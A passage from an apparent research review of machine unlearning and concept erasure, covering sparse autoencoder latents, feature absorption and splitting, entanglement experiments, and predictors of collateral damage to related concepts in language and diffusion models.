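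*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that the procedure also works in the larger Gemma-2-2B, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results in three language models using a faster way to choose latents. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), autoencoders specialized for a narrow subject improved worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percent over a general one. The general autoencoder had apparently missed features that the network encoded.

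### Removing knowledge through latents

Removing knowledge from a language model has proved harder than removing a signal from a classifier. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, using questions from WMDP-Bio, the test of hazardous biology. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options, which left 172 of 1,273 questions for one of their two Gemma models.

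One latent in that model responded to text about evolution and natural selection. When the researchers set it to zero, the model still answered a question about antibiotic resistance in bats correctly, with a probability above 99 percent. They had to lower the latent to about −18 before the answer reliably changed. The model then gave one particular wrong option a probability above 99 percent instead of spreading probability across the options. If this latent had been the model's only unit for the relevant knowledge, setting it to zero should have been enough to change the answer.

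The researchers also checked whether the latents' own directions mattered. They still used the biology latents to detect relevant text, but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen latents. This removed much less knowledge in one model, but worked about as well as before in the other. In the second model, the biology latents may have mainly detected relevant text, and any large enough push may have been able to remove the knowledge.

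When Farrell and colleagues set several latents to negative values at once, they could remove about as much knowledge as RMU, the fine-tuning method that disrupts representations of hazardous text. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell more than with RMU, but the model's predictions of ordinary web text worsened less.

Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, deliberately used different latents for detection and intervention. Whenever any of ten biology latents rose above a threshold, their most aggressive method set a separate latent associated with refusals to −500. This lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 58.6 to 27.2 percent, close to chance, and accuracy on a set of general subjects from 57.1 to 53.5 percent. RMU lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy to 31.5 percent with no loss on the general subjects.

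This method uses the latents to detect hazardous biology, while the knowledge itself stays in the weights. Both studies measured side effects mainly on subjects such as history, geography and computer science, so their scores don't measure the effect on harmless biology, the related subject most at risk of damage.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues did test related concepts. They removed 11 concepts one at a time with their method PISCES, which uses latents to edit the model's weights. They then asked open questions about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel for Harry Potter. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's. The last column shows accuracy on the removed concept after further training on related text that did not contain the answers.

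| Model | Method | Target | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

PISCES preserved similar subjects much better than ELM in both models. Its lead over RMU is less certain, because each score for similar subjects has a margin of error of about five points. Even with PISCES, the models lost 12 to 16 percent of their accuracy on similar subjects and almost none on MMLU, so the damage was still concentrated near the target concept.

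The method worked best for concepts such as golf and baseball, for which the dictionary contained clearly matching latents. It did worse for uranium, which had no such latents. Across the 11 concepts, the better the latents matched the target, the less knowledge of it remained in the model (a correlation of −0.72). MMLU scores tended to be lower when removing a concept required editing more latents, probably because each edited weight vector adds a small reconstruction error. Some of the damage may therefore come from the autoencoder rather than from overlap between concepts in the network.

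### When one latent becomes several

Which latents match a concept depends on the size of the dictionary. In a small dictionary, one latent responded to text in base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A larger dictionary had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in base64. Switching off one latent may therefore remove only part of a concept if the dictionary is large, or more than the intended concept if it is small.

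Psychologists have asked a similar question about categories. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues argued in 1976 that people have a basic level of categorization. They usually call something a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair, because chairs have a lot in common with one another and much less with tables. The analogy is limited because psychologists can observe which name people use first, whereas a dictionary's level of detail depends on settings that researchers choose.

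Because of splitting, finding a latent for "cat" in one dictionary is not enough to establish that "cat" is one of the network's own units. The network could still have a unit for the broader concept. For example, it could have one feature for base64 and others for its parts, and autoencoders of different sizes could pick up different ones.

Small dictionaries also miss some of the information in a network. Leask and colleagues compared autoencoders of different sizes for GPT-2 Small by moving latents from one into another. A dictionary of 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger one's.

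Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which is that they can merge separate concepts into one latent. Suppose that a network has three features for colors and three for shapes, and that each picture shows one colored shape. Six latents could describe every picture, with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", needs only one active at a time. If the features are perpendicular and every direction has length one, a blue square that has two latent values of 1 in the first dictionary, for a total of 2, has a single value of 1.41 in the second. The penalty that favored the direction of "cat" over the directions of single units therefore also favors "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square".

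Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are compounds like this by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary. It accounted for 55 percent of the variation among the directions, using about four of its 2,304 units for each one. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany and others, including one for words that begin with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

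If the network itself builds "Einstein" from these parts, removing the latent's whole direction would also remove part of how the network represents other scientists. But an autoencoder can produce compound latents even when the network's features are independent, so the result does not show how the network represents Einstein. The unexplained 45 percent might also include something specific to him.

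### The latent that ignored "short"

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a failure that clearly comes from the tool. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, one latent seemed to represent words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for that word activated instead.

The researchers call this absorption and proved that the sparsity penalty encourages it, even when the network's features are perfectly separate. Let *a* be the direction for "starts with S" and *b* the direction for "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The word "short" always has both features, so its representation is *a* + *b*. Other words with S are represented as *a*. Now consider two latents that depend on a number *δ* between 0 and 1:

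- The first takes its value from the dot product of the representation with *a* − *δb*, and adds *a* to the reconstruction.
- The second takes its value from the dot product with *b*, and adds *b* + *δa*.

For other words with S, the values are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is *a*. For "short", they are 1 − *δ* and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − *δ*)*a* + (*b* + *δa*) = *a* + *b*

The reconstruction is perfect whatever *δ* is, but the values for "short" add up to 2 − *δ*. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by raising *δ* to 1, at which point the first latent no longer responds to "short". If 5 percent of inputs are "short" and 20 percent are other words with S, the average sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Many autoencoders require every direction to have length one. The values for "short" then add up to 1.41 instead of 1, which is still less than 2.

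Absorption can cause collateral damage even between features whose directions are orthogonal. Suppose that *a* is the network's direction for "feline" and *b* its direction for "cat", and that a lynx has the "feline" feature but not the "cat" feature. After full absorption, the "cat" latent points along *a* + *b*, at a cosine of 0.71 to "feline". Projecting out this direction halves the lynx's "feline" readout, whereas projecting out *b* would leave it unchanged. Switching off the "feline" latent would not affect cats, because that latent does not activate on them.

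The "short" latent in Gemma behaved as this account predicts. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active. When the researchers switched it off, the model became much less able to name the word's first letter. When they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching the latent off had little effect. The network therefore had a usable direction for "starts with S", which the autoencoder had divided between latents.

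Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders, so making them larger is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Different seeds, different latents

An autoencoder's training starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If latents were the network's own units, different seeds should produce mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of the latents recurred across seeds. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on the sum of latent values were more consistent across seeds than those that kept a fixed number of latents active.

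When autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds find different latents, the differences come from the autoencoders. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur across seeds account for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct representations and preserve the network's predictions. The other latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but they are not just noise. In artificial data with known features, autoencoders with different seeds could find the same small subspace and divide it into different latents, much as two people can draw different pairs of axes on the same sheet of paper. In such cases, the subspace may be a real unit of the network even though no single latent is.

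Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing matching latents has the same effect, which is the important question for concept removal. In two networks that process images, Li removed a latent, separately removed its closest match from an autoencoder with another seed, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

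The share of pairs that passed was 12, 41 or 70 percent, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. In every pair that passed, the latents pointed in similar directions and responded to similar inputs, but some pairs like this failed. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of 512 close matches failed. Two developers could therefore remove "the same" latent from the same network and damage other concepts differently.

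When a latent had no close match in the second autoencoder, Li looked for a weighted combination of all that autoencoder's latents that would have the same effect. In each setting, this worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of pairs without a close match. If the second autoencoder had divided the same unit among several latents, a combination should have worked more often, unless the latents combine in a more complicated way. Smaller dictionaries may be more reproducible, since halving the number of latents at one layer raised the share of pairs that passed from 41 to 70 percent.

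### Concepts that form a circle

Some concepts may not have units of their own because the network represents them as points on a shared shape. Leask and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who found a cluster of GPT-2 latents that together represent the days of the week as points on a circle.

If a network represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle around zero, two perpendicular directions are enough to describe them all. But most days would then need two active latents, so the sparsity penalty favors a separate latent for each day. These seven latents would look like independent units. A latent with a high enough threshold could respond to Tuesday alone, and switching it off would leave the representations of the other days unchanged.

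Projecting out the direction for Tuesday would do much more damage, and the damage would not decrease steadily with distance around the week. By the squared-cosine formula, the readouts would fall by 39 percent for Monday and Wednesday, 5 percent for Sunday and Thursday, and 81 percent for Friday and Saturday, which lie almost opposite Tuesday.

Later layers might also use the whole circle of days, for example to work out which day comes after Monday. The network could then still arrive at Tuesday after a developer switched off the latent for Tuesday. In that case, the circle would be the network's unit, and the latents for individual days would be a convenient way to describe positions on it.

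The arrangement of concepts also limits what latents can isolate. In many autoencoders, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the representation's numbers exceeds a threshold. If the sum exceeds the threshold for the representations of two cats, it also does so for every point on the straight line between them, so if a lynx lies on that line, any latent active for both cats is also active for the lynx. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this limit and concluded that splitting does not always solve the problem, especially when one concept is part of another.

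Colors illustrate a milder case. Suppose a network arranged them on a wheel with gray in the center. One latent could isolate red, which lies on the edge, but any latent that is active for gray would also be active for some of the colors around it. Researchers could still easily separate gray from the other colors, but they would need at least three latents that are all active together only near the center.

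### Tools that do not need a complete list

Latents can still be useful even if they aren't the network's true units. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

A unit must match a concept more closely to be useful for removing the concept than for monitoring it. A monitor for cats can be useful even if it occasionally mistakes a lynx for a cat, but switching off a unit that responds to both would also damage the network's concept of a lynx.

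## Does overlap inside the model cause and predict the damage?

Concepts that overlap inside a network usually also resemble each other, share vocabulary and occur together in the training data, so comparing different concepts cannot show which of these factors causes collateral damage. A test of overlap alone would keep the concepts, the data and the removal method the same and change only how much the concepts overlap inside the network. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came close to this with six small language models in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They studied entanglement, the degree to which two domains of knowledge share structure inside a network.

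### Six models that store biology differently

Each model has 254 million parameters and was trained on the same English Wikipedia text. Wybitul and colleagues divided the articles into three domains. Biology, about 3.7 percent of the text, was the domain to be removed from the models later. Medicine, chemistry and earth science formed an adjacent domain. Everything else, from history to the other sciences, was the retain domain.

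Researchers have used selective gradient masking to control entanglement. Training adjusts each parameter according to its gradient, which measures how a small change to that parameter would affect the loss (the model's prediction error). Selective gradient masking sets some of these gradients to zero, so that training on a given passage changes only part of the network. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduced the technique to confine knowledge of a subject to a small group of parameters that a developer can later delete.

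In each layer, Wybitul and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Masked training then treated passages in three ways:

- For biology passages, the whole network made the predictions, but training updated only the reserved parameters.
- For a random 10 percent of the other passages, the reserved parameters were zero, so the rest of the network learned to manage without them.
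- For the remaining passages, training updated everything as usual.

Wybitul and colleagues applied masking during the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training, depending on which of the six models they were training. They kept the reserved parameters because they wanted all six models to retain knowledge of biology but differ in how separately they stored it.

### Measuring entanglement

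To check that masking had worked, the researchers gave each model passages from two domains. They averaged the final layer's representations over each passage and rescaled the result to length one. This produced a cloud of points for each domain, and they compared the clouds using three measures.

One of these, the variance entanglement score, comes from Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*. It divides the spread within the clouds by the separation between them:

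(*V*_F + *V*_R) / ½(‖*μ*_F − *μ*‖² + ‖*μ*_R − *μ*‖²)

Here *V*_F is the average squared distance of the forget points from their mean *μ*_F, *V*_R and *μ*_R are the corresponding values for the retain points, and *μ* is the mean of all the points. In one dimension, forget points at 3 and 5 and retain points at 5 and 7 give a score of 2. Moving the forget points to 1 and 3 and the retain points to 7 and 9 lowers the score to 0.22.

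The other two measures rise as the clouds separate. Maximum mean discrepancy compares the clouds' averages after transforming the points so that the averages also reflect the clouds' shapes. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other, averaged over 512 random directions.

By all three measures, more masking separated biology further from the other domains. The biggest change came between 40 and 60 percent masking, so the six models fall into two groups rather than spreading out evenly. The retain and adjacent domains were masked identically but also moved apart, though only a quarter to a third as much. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this is because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology.

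### How much less damage the separated models suffered

The researchers then made every model forget biology with three methods, none of which used information about how the models had been trained. Weighted gradient ascent trains a model to predict biology badly, especially where it was most confident, while still training it normally on the retain domain. Weight divergence regularization trains only on the retain domain while pushing the weights away from their original values. RMU disrupts the model's representations of biology text while keeping those of retained text unchanged.

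They tried four to six settings of each method, with five random seeds per setting. They compared models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which makes perplexity about 1.5 times as high. The table compares the most separated models with the model without masking.

| Method | Damage to the retain domain | Damage to the adjacent domain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
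| Weight divergence | About 1.3 times less, but error ranges overlap | Less on average, but error ranges overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear difference |

The adjacent domain is the closest equivalent to a lynx when the target is a cat. It was damaged more than the retain domain, and none of the methods trained on it, so nothing protected it directly. The fourfold difference with gradient ascent is therefore good evidence that a model's internal organization affects damage to neighbors. The RMU result is harder to interpret because RMU did so little damage that a difference would be difficult to detect.

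Weight divergence never trains on biology text, so its updates don't target biology. It may therefore depend less on entanglement, the structure that biology shares with other subjects.

The pattern on the retain domain had one exception. With RMU, the model with only 20 percent masking did about as well as the most separated models. An accident in that model's original training could be responsible, because the five seeds repeated only the unlearning.

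### What else the masking changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking may have altered other properties of the models. The most obvious is where biology is stored, since masking concentrates it in a few parameters. *Beyond Data Filtering* found that even unlabeled examples of the masked subject then mainly update those parameters. Gradient ascent on biology would presumably do the same, leaving most of the network alone even though the method uses no information about where biology is stored.

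Whether this is a flaw depends on what entanglement means. Wybitul and colleagues count shared parameters as one form of entanglement, so by their definition, moving biology into its own parameters reduces it. But their three measures compare representations, not parameters. The experiment doesn't show that separating the representations would help if both domains still used the same parameters.

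The models also started with different losses, so the researchers measured each model's change from its own starting point. But a rise of 0.4 may not mean that a model that knew biology well lost the same share of its knowledge as one that knew it poorly. Even so, the experiment rules out the two main alternative explanations in earlier work, because the data and the unlearning methods were the same for all six models.

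### Earlier tests changed the data

Zhao and colleagues tested the same model with different sets of training images to forget. They ranked the images by distance from the average representation and took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of the ranking. On one dataset, this produced average entanglement scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

They compared each unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. To score a method, they took the difference in accuracy between the two models on the forget set, the retained images and new images, subtracted each difference from 1, and multiplied the results. For example, differences of 10, 5 and 5 percentage points give 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81. All the unlearning methods scored worse when entanglement was high. Methods that train a model on incorrect labels did especially badly, perhaps because forcing one image into the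 wrong class also pushes similar images toward that class.

However, images near the average probably differ from unusual ones in more than entanglement. The same study found that images the model had memorized more strongly are harder to unlearn, so changing the forget set can change the difficulty for reasons other than entanglement. The score also combines damage with incomplete forgetting, so a low value doesn't show which occurred.

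Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, varied the retain set instead. They removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the language model Zephyr 7B. In the "low-entanglement" setting, the retain set came from Wikipedia. In the "high-entanglement" setting, it came from the same field as the hazardous text and shared 20.8 percent of its words with that text in biology and 27.5 percent in cybersecurity. They compared RMU with their own method, SRMU, which mainly changes the parts of a representation that are more active on hazardous text than on retained text.

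| Method | Retain set | MMLU | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 58.5 | 64.7 | 44.8 |
| RMU | Wikipedia | 56.9 | 28.8 | 28.0 |
| RMU | Same field | 51.9 | 48.5 | 41.1 |
| SRMU | Wikipedia | 57.1 | 28.5 | 25.8 |
| SRMU | Same field | 52.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |

With a retain set from the same field, both methods removed less hazardous knowledge and did more damage to general knowledge. But the original model, and therefore its internal entanglement, was the same in both settings, and only the retain set changed. Disrupting some biology passages conflicts with preserving very similar ones, so it is not surprising that the methods removed less. The MMLU scores may have been lower simply because text about biology or cybersecurity does little to protect a model's knowledge of history or law.

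### Do ordinary models differ enough?

*RippleBench* found that ELM produced nearly the same ripple curve on four model families, which suggests that the method matters more than the model. This is compatible with the results of Wybitul and colleagues, because entanglement can cause damage and still matter less than the choice of method. In their experiment, RMU did about a hundred times less damage to the retain domain than weight divergence did, while the most and least separated models differed by a factor of about four.

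The four *RippleBench* families may also differ too little in entanglement for its effect to be visible. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, and all four are transformers trained mostly on large collections of web text. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, even a model masked during the last 40 percent of training had entanglement scores and damage from gradient ascent close to those of the unmasked model. If ordinary models differ by no more than this, their ripple curves should look alike. Researchers could check by calculating the four families' entanglement scores.

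Some ordinary training choices may produce larger differences. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared networks before and after grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples that can occur long after a network has fitted its training data. After grokking, the gradients for the forget and retain sets were less similar, and unlearning did less collateral damage. This fits the entanglement explanation, but the networks also generalized better, which could itself have made them more robust.

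### Why gradients should predict damage

Entanglement scores compare whole domains, so a developer needs a measure for each pair of concepts to predict which individual concepts will be damaged. Gradients are a natural choice because many unlearning methods use them to change the weights.

Let *g*_A be the gradient of the loss on the target A, and *g*_B the gradient of the loss on another concept B. One step of gradient ascent adds *ηg*_A to the weights, where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on B changes by approximately

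*η*(*g*_A·*g*_B)

*Confess What You Know* (2026) uses this approximation to study how unlearning one set of data, A, affects another, B. If their gradients are perpendicular, performance on B doesn't change. If the gradients point in similar directions, performance on B gets worse along with performance on A, and if they point in opposite directions, performance on B improves.

Training a model on new facts moves its weights the opposite way along the gradient from removing facts, so it should instead damage old facts whose gradients point away from those of the new ones. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) tested this by teaching language models answers they had previously got wrong. Among the facts with negative gradient similarity to the new ones, the models mostly forgot those with the most negative values.

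The dot product is the same in both directions, but damage at equal forgetting need not be. The same step raises the loss on A itself by about *η*(*g*_A·*g*_A). The damage to B for each unit of forgetting on A is therefore

(*g*_A·*g*_B) / (*g*_A·*g*_A)

This has the same form as the measure Hu and colleagues used for edits to individual facts, so it has the same asymmetry, in which the concept with the larger gradient is damaged more.

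Gradients tend to be larger on examples that a model predicts poorly. This might help explain why removals damaged oboes and bell cotes so easily in NetFive, although the dot product would also have to be positive. These formulas hold only for small steps, but real unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change during the process.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, proved a result that covers several steps in a simpler case. They studied linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of an example's features. The model unlearns one example *x*_f by gradient ascent, and they compare its error on another example *x*_q with that of a model retrained without *x*_f. With a large dataset, the expected extra squared error is approximately

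(*x*_q·*x*_f)² *cσ*²

where *σ*² is the amount of noise in the data and *c* does not depend on *x*_q. For examples of length one, a cosine of 0.6 to the forgotten example therefore causes 36 times as much extra error as a cosine of 0.1. The loss from projection depends on the same squared cosine.

Experiments on neural networks showed a pattern similar to the one in linear regression. When Dolgova and Stich removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits whose representations were closest to that of 9 lost the most accuracy relative to a retrained model. They also proved, for a related linear model, that further training on the whole retain set can repair the model's predictions on that set without repairing them on new inputs that resemble the forgotten examples.

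### Predicting damage from text alone

Text embeddings are cheaper than gradients because a developer can calculate them without running the model that is to unlearn. Su and colleagues used them to predict a damage ratio for pairs of passage sets:

log(rise in perplexity on the other set) / log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

Here each rise is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before. A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means that perplexity on the other set rose as much as on the forget set. For gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B, the average rises reported earlier give ratios of about 0.81 within the same subject area and 0.54 for other subjects.

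The distance between the average embeddings of the two sets was the strongest single predictor. Used alone on Llama, it had a rank correlation with damage of 0.43 for gradient ascent, 0.35 for NPO (which treats the forgotten passages as answers to avoid) and 0.60 for UNDIAL (which trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions). Each test used a subject area absent from the predictor's training data. Using 80 features, including text length and how similar the passages within each set were, raised the first two correlations to 0.54 and 0.56 and left the third unchanged.

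The paper also reports much higher correlations for the full version, including 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL across both language models. These are hard to reconcile with the lower figures because the paper describes the same kind of test in both places. Embeddings clearly contain useful information about damage, but how much is uncertain.

Unlike a distance, the fuller predictor can predict asymmetric damage, because it can use different features for the forget set and the other set. Su and colleagues tested it on sets of 50 passages, so it may not work as well for individual concepts.

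### When unlearning spreads to unlisted private details

Language models can lose information that has no obvious link to the target. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Enron emails, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn a fifth of the private details in them, such as email addresses. Before unlearning, direct questions recovered 14.53 percent of the private details. Afterward, they recovered 0.49 percent of the details targeted for unlearning and 0.43 percent of the others.

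For each unlisted detail, the researchers measured how much less likely the model had become to produce it. They then compared three possible predictors of that loss:

- The dot product between its gradient and the average gradient of the listed details had a correlation of 0.73 with the loss for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO.
- The similarity of its internal activations to those of the listed details had a correlation of at most 0.36. There was no meaningful correlation at the input, and one began to appear only around layer 16.
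- Its closeness to the listed details in the network of who had emailed whom had a correlation of −0.05, which is effectively zero.

Gradient similarity had an advantage in predicting the damage from gradient ascent, because that method uses gradients to change the weights. NPO is a more independent test, and the correlation there was weaker. The questions also all had the same form ("Tell me the email of …"), so the model may have partly learned to stop answering such questions. That would explain why listed and unlisted details disappeared together, but not why the loss was greater for details with more similar gradients.

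The email network's failure to predict the damage shows that damage does not have to follow links that people can name. But the fact that two people exchanged emails reveals almost nothing about their addresses, so storing those addresses together would have been of little use to the model. Meaningful links, such as the one between cats and lynxes, could still predict damage better.

### Gradients and the spread of edited facts

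Earlier evidence that gradients predict these effects comes from editing facts instead of removing them. If a developer changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, for example, the model should also change its answer about his language to Arabic. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original fact and the related one. Across two language models and two editing methods, this similarity correlated at up to 0.85 with how well the change spread.

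Gradients were also similar in cases where an edit spread but should not have. After the edit, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar. When the researchers edited a fact in one language and asked about it in another, the gradients had almost nothing in common and the change rarely carried over.

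For facts that were supposed to stay the same, Qin and colleagues report in their appendix no significant correlation between gradient similarity and the change in the model's answers. They take this as a sign that the measure is specific to facts that should change, but it also means that their high correlation is not evidence that gradients can predict collateral damage to related facts. Their data also formed two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. A gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if the measure predicts little within each one.

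### Activation overlap

Other studies found that facts with activations similar to the target's are damaged more. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) reports that a model's answers to retained questions changed more when their representations were closer to the forget set. In *GONE* (2026), the probability of a correct answer differed by 10 percent between the quarter of retained facts most similar to the forgotten ones and the quarter least similar. The study's method protected the most similar facts, so the difference might have been larger without that protection.

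Activation overlap can also reveal pairs that a person would not see as related. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, inserted the names of entities, such as companies and medical concepts, into the same set of sentences and recorded the model's representations of the names. They rescaled these representations to vary equally in all directions, because a language model's raw representations are almost all similar. They counted two entities as overlapping if the cosine similarity between their rescaled representations was at least 0.9 in any layer.

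Across 10,078 overlapping pairs, the average internal overlap was 0.991, which is high because the researchers selected the pairs for it. The average spelling overlap between their names was only 0.072, and the average similarity of their text embeddings was 0.657. The embedding figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for pairs that do not overlap, but it suggests that many of these pairs are related in meaning even if they are not near-synonyms.

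The measure also depends heavily on context. For 30 of the pairs, the representations of the names had an average cosine similarity of 0.9996 in the layers where the researchers had detected overlap. When the researchers measured the same names inside questions about the entities, the average fell to 0.26, compared with 0.13 for control pairs. A developer who measured overlap only from names could greatly overestimate how much two concepts share.

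### Co-occurrence predicts what survives

Correlated data could damage related concepts, so how often two things occur together is another possible predictor. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, built networks of entities that appear together in the Harry Potter books and in Wikipedia articles on US senators. They scored each question by the entities it mentions:

score = sum of *n* × 0.85^*h* over all the entities

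Here *n* is the number of times the question mentions an entity, and *h* is the number of links from that entity to the nearest major one. If a question mentions Harry and a character two links away once each, its score is 1 + 0.72 = 1.72.

The original models were more likely to answer a question correctly if it had a higher score, meaning that the fact it tested was better connected (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After WHP, which trains a model to give generic answers, the correlation was weaker but still positive (0.16 to 0.33). After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's other predictions, it was negative (−0.14 to −0.25) in all eight combinations of model and subject, so the models were less likely to answer correctly when the fact was well connected.

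Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other forgotten facts, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. To test whether the connections were responsible, they rewrote questions to mention additional connected entities. With the rewritten questions, correct answers rose from 11 to 69 percent after unlearning with WHP but fell from 13 to 4 percent after unlearning with gradient ascent. Extra names can act as hints, which might explain the rise but not the fall.

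They also trained a classifier to predict whether a model would answer correctly, and its AUROC reached 0.834 on new questions. That score can't be attributed to co-occurrence alone, because the classifier was also given the model's size, the unlearning method and the question's phrasing, and the test included the original models, which are easy to tell apart from the unlearned ones. More importantly, the classifier did not predict which neighbors are damaged, since it was only used to predict which parts of the target survive.

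### Comparing the predictors

The table compares the main results. "Unlisted details" are the private details that the model in *PrivUn* lost even though they were not in its forget set.

| Predictor | What the researchers predicted | Data | How well it worked | Can it be asymmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity judgments | Distance from a topic, not damage | Wikipedia articles (*RippleBench*) | Not tested on damage | Yes |
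| Text-embedding distance | Damage relative to forgetting | Wikipedia passages (Su and colleagues) | Rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.60 | Only with added features |
| Activation overlap | Loss of unlisted details | Enron emails (*PrivUn*) | Correlation of up to 0.36 | Not as a cosine |
| Gradient similarity | Loss of unlisted details | Enron emails (*PrivUn*) | Correlation of 0.73 or 0.55, depending on the method | Yes, if divided by forgetting on the target |
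| Gradient similarity | Spread of an edit | Facts about people and other entities (Qin and colleagues) | Correlation of up to 0.85, but none for facts that should not change | Not as a cosine |
| Co-occurrence | Survival of target facts | Harry Potter and US senators (Shah and colleagues) | AUC of up to 0.834, with other features | Does not compare pairs |

The figures in different rows can't be used to rank the predictors, because the studies predicted different things. Only *PrivUn* compared gradients and activations as predictors of the same losses, and gradients were better. If a developer can calculate gradients, they are probably the better choice for methods that follow gradients closely. Activation overlap might work better for a method such as RMU, which changes representations directly.

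The NetFive damage matrix, which covers 600 ordered pairs of different concepts, would allow a fairer comparison. Researchers could collect human similarity ratings for those pairs, calculate the other four predictors, and see which of the five best predicts both the size of the damage and which concept in each pair is damaged more when the other is removed.

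## How the damage should be measured

A predictor of damage can only be as good as the scores researchers test it against, and those scores depend on which changes count as damage. A model that forgets "cat" should presumably forget "kitten" too, but not "lynx". Given the prompt "a tabby cat on a sofa", it should leave out the cat and still draw the sofa. Researchers have to settle such cases before testing, because whether a loss on kittens counts as success or damage depends on whether kittens are part of the target.

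### Deciding what should go with the target

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) settles these cases with a tree of concepts. In its Side Effect Evaluation benchmark, broad categories such as "vehicle" branch into objects such as "car", and objects branch into descriptions such as "red car" and "small red wooden car". The erase set contains the target and everything below it in the tree, and the preserve set contains everything else. Removing "car" should therefore remove red cars but not buses.

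The benchmark covers 79 everyday objects. A description can include one of three sizes, one of three colors and one of three materials, or omit any of these, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 descriptions per object and 5,056 in total. The researchers tested six removal methods on Stable Diffusion, generated four images per description, and used CLIP and three other models to check what the images showed.

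The original model drew concepts in the preserve set correctly 92.2 percent of the time, as measured with CLIP. The rate fell to 66.9 percent with UCE and to between 53.3 and 57.6 percent with the other five methods. The damage was greater for concepts closer to the target, whether closeness was measured by text embeddings or by the number of differing attributes. For example, after any of the six methods removed "blue couch", the model could not draw a blue chair. UCE removed less of the erase set than RECE did, so comparing the damage from those two is not entirely fair. But UCE removed slightly more than ESD and SPM and still preserved more.

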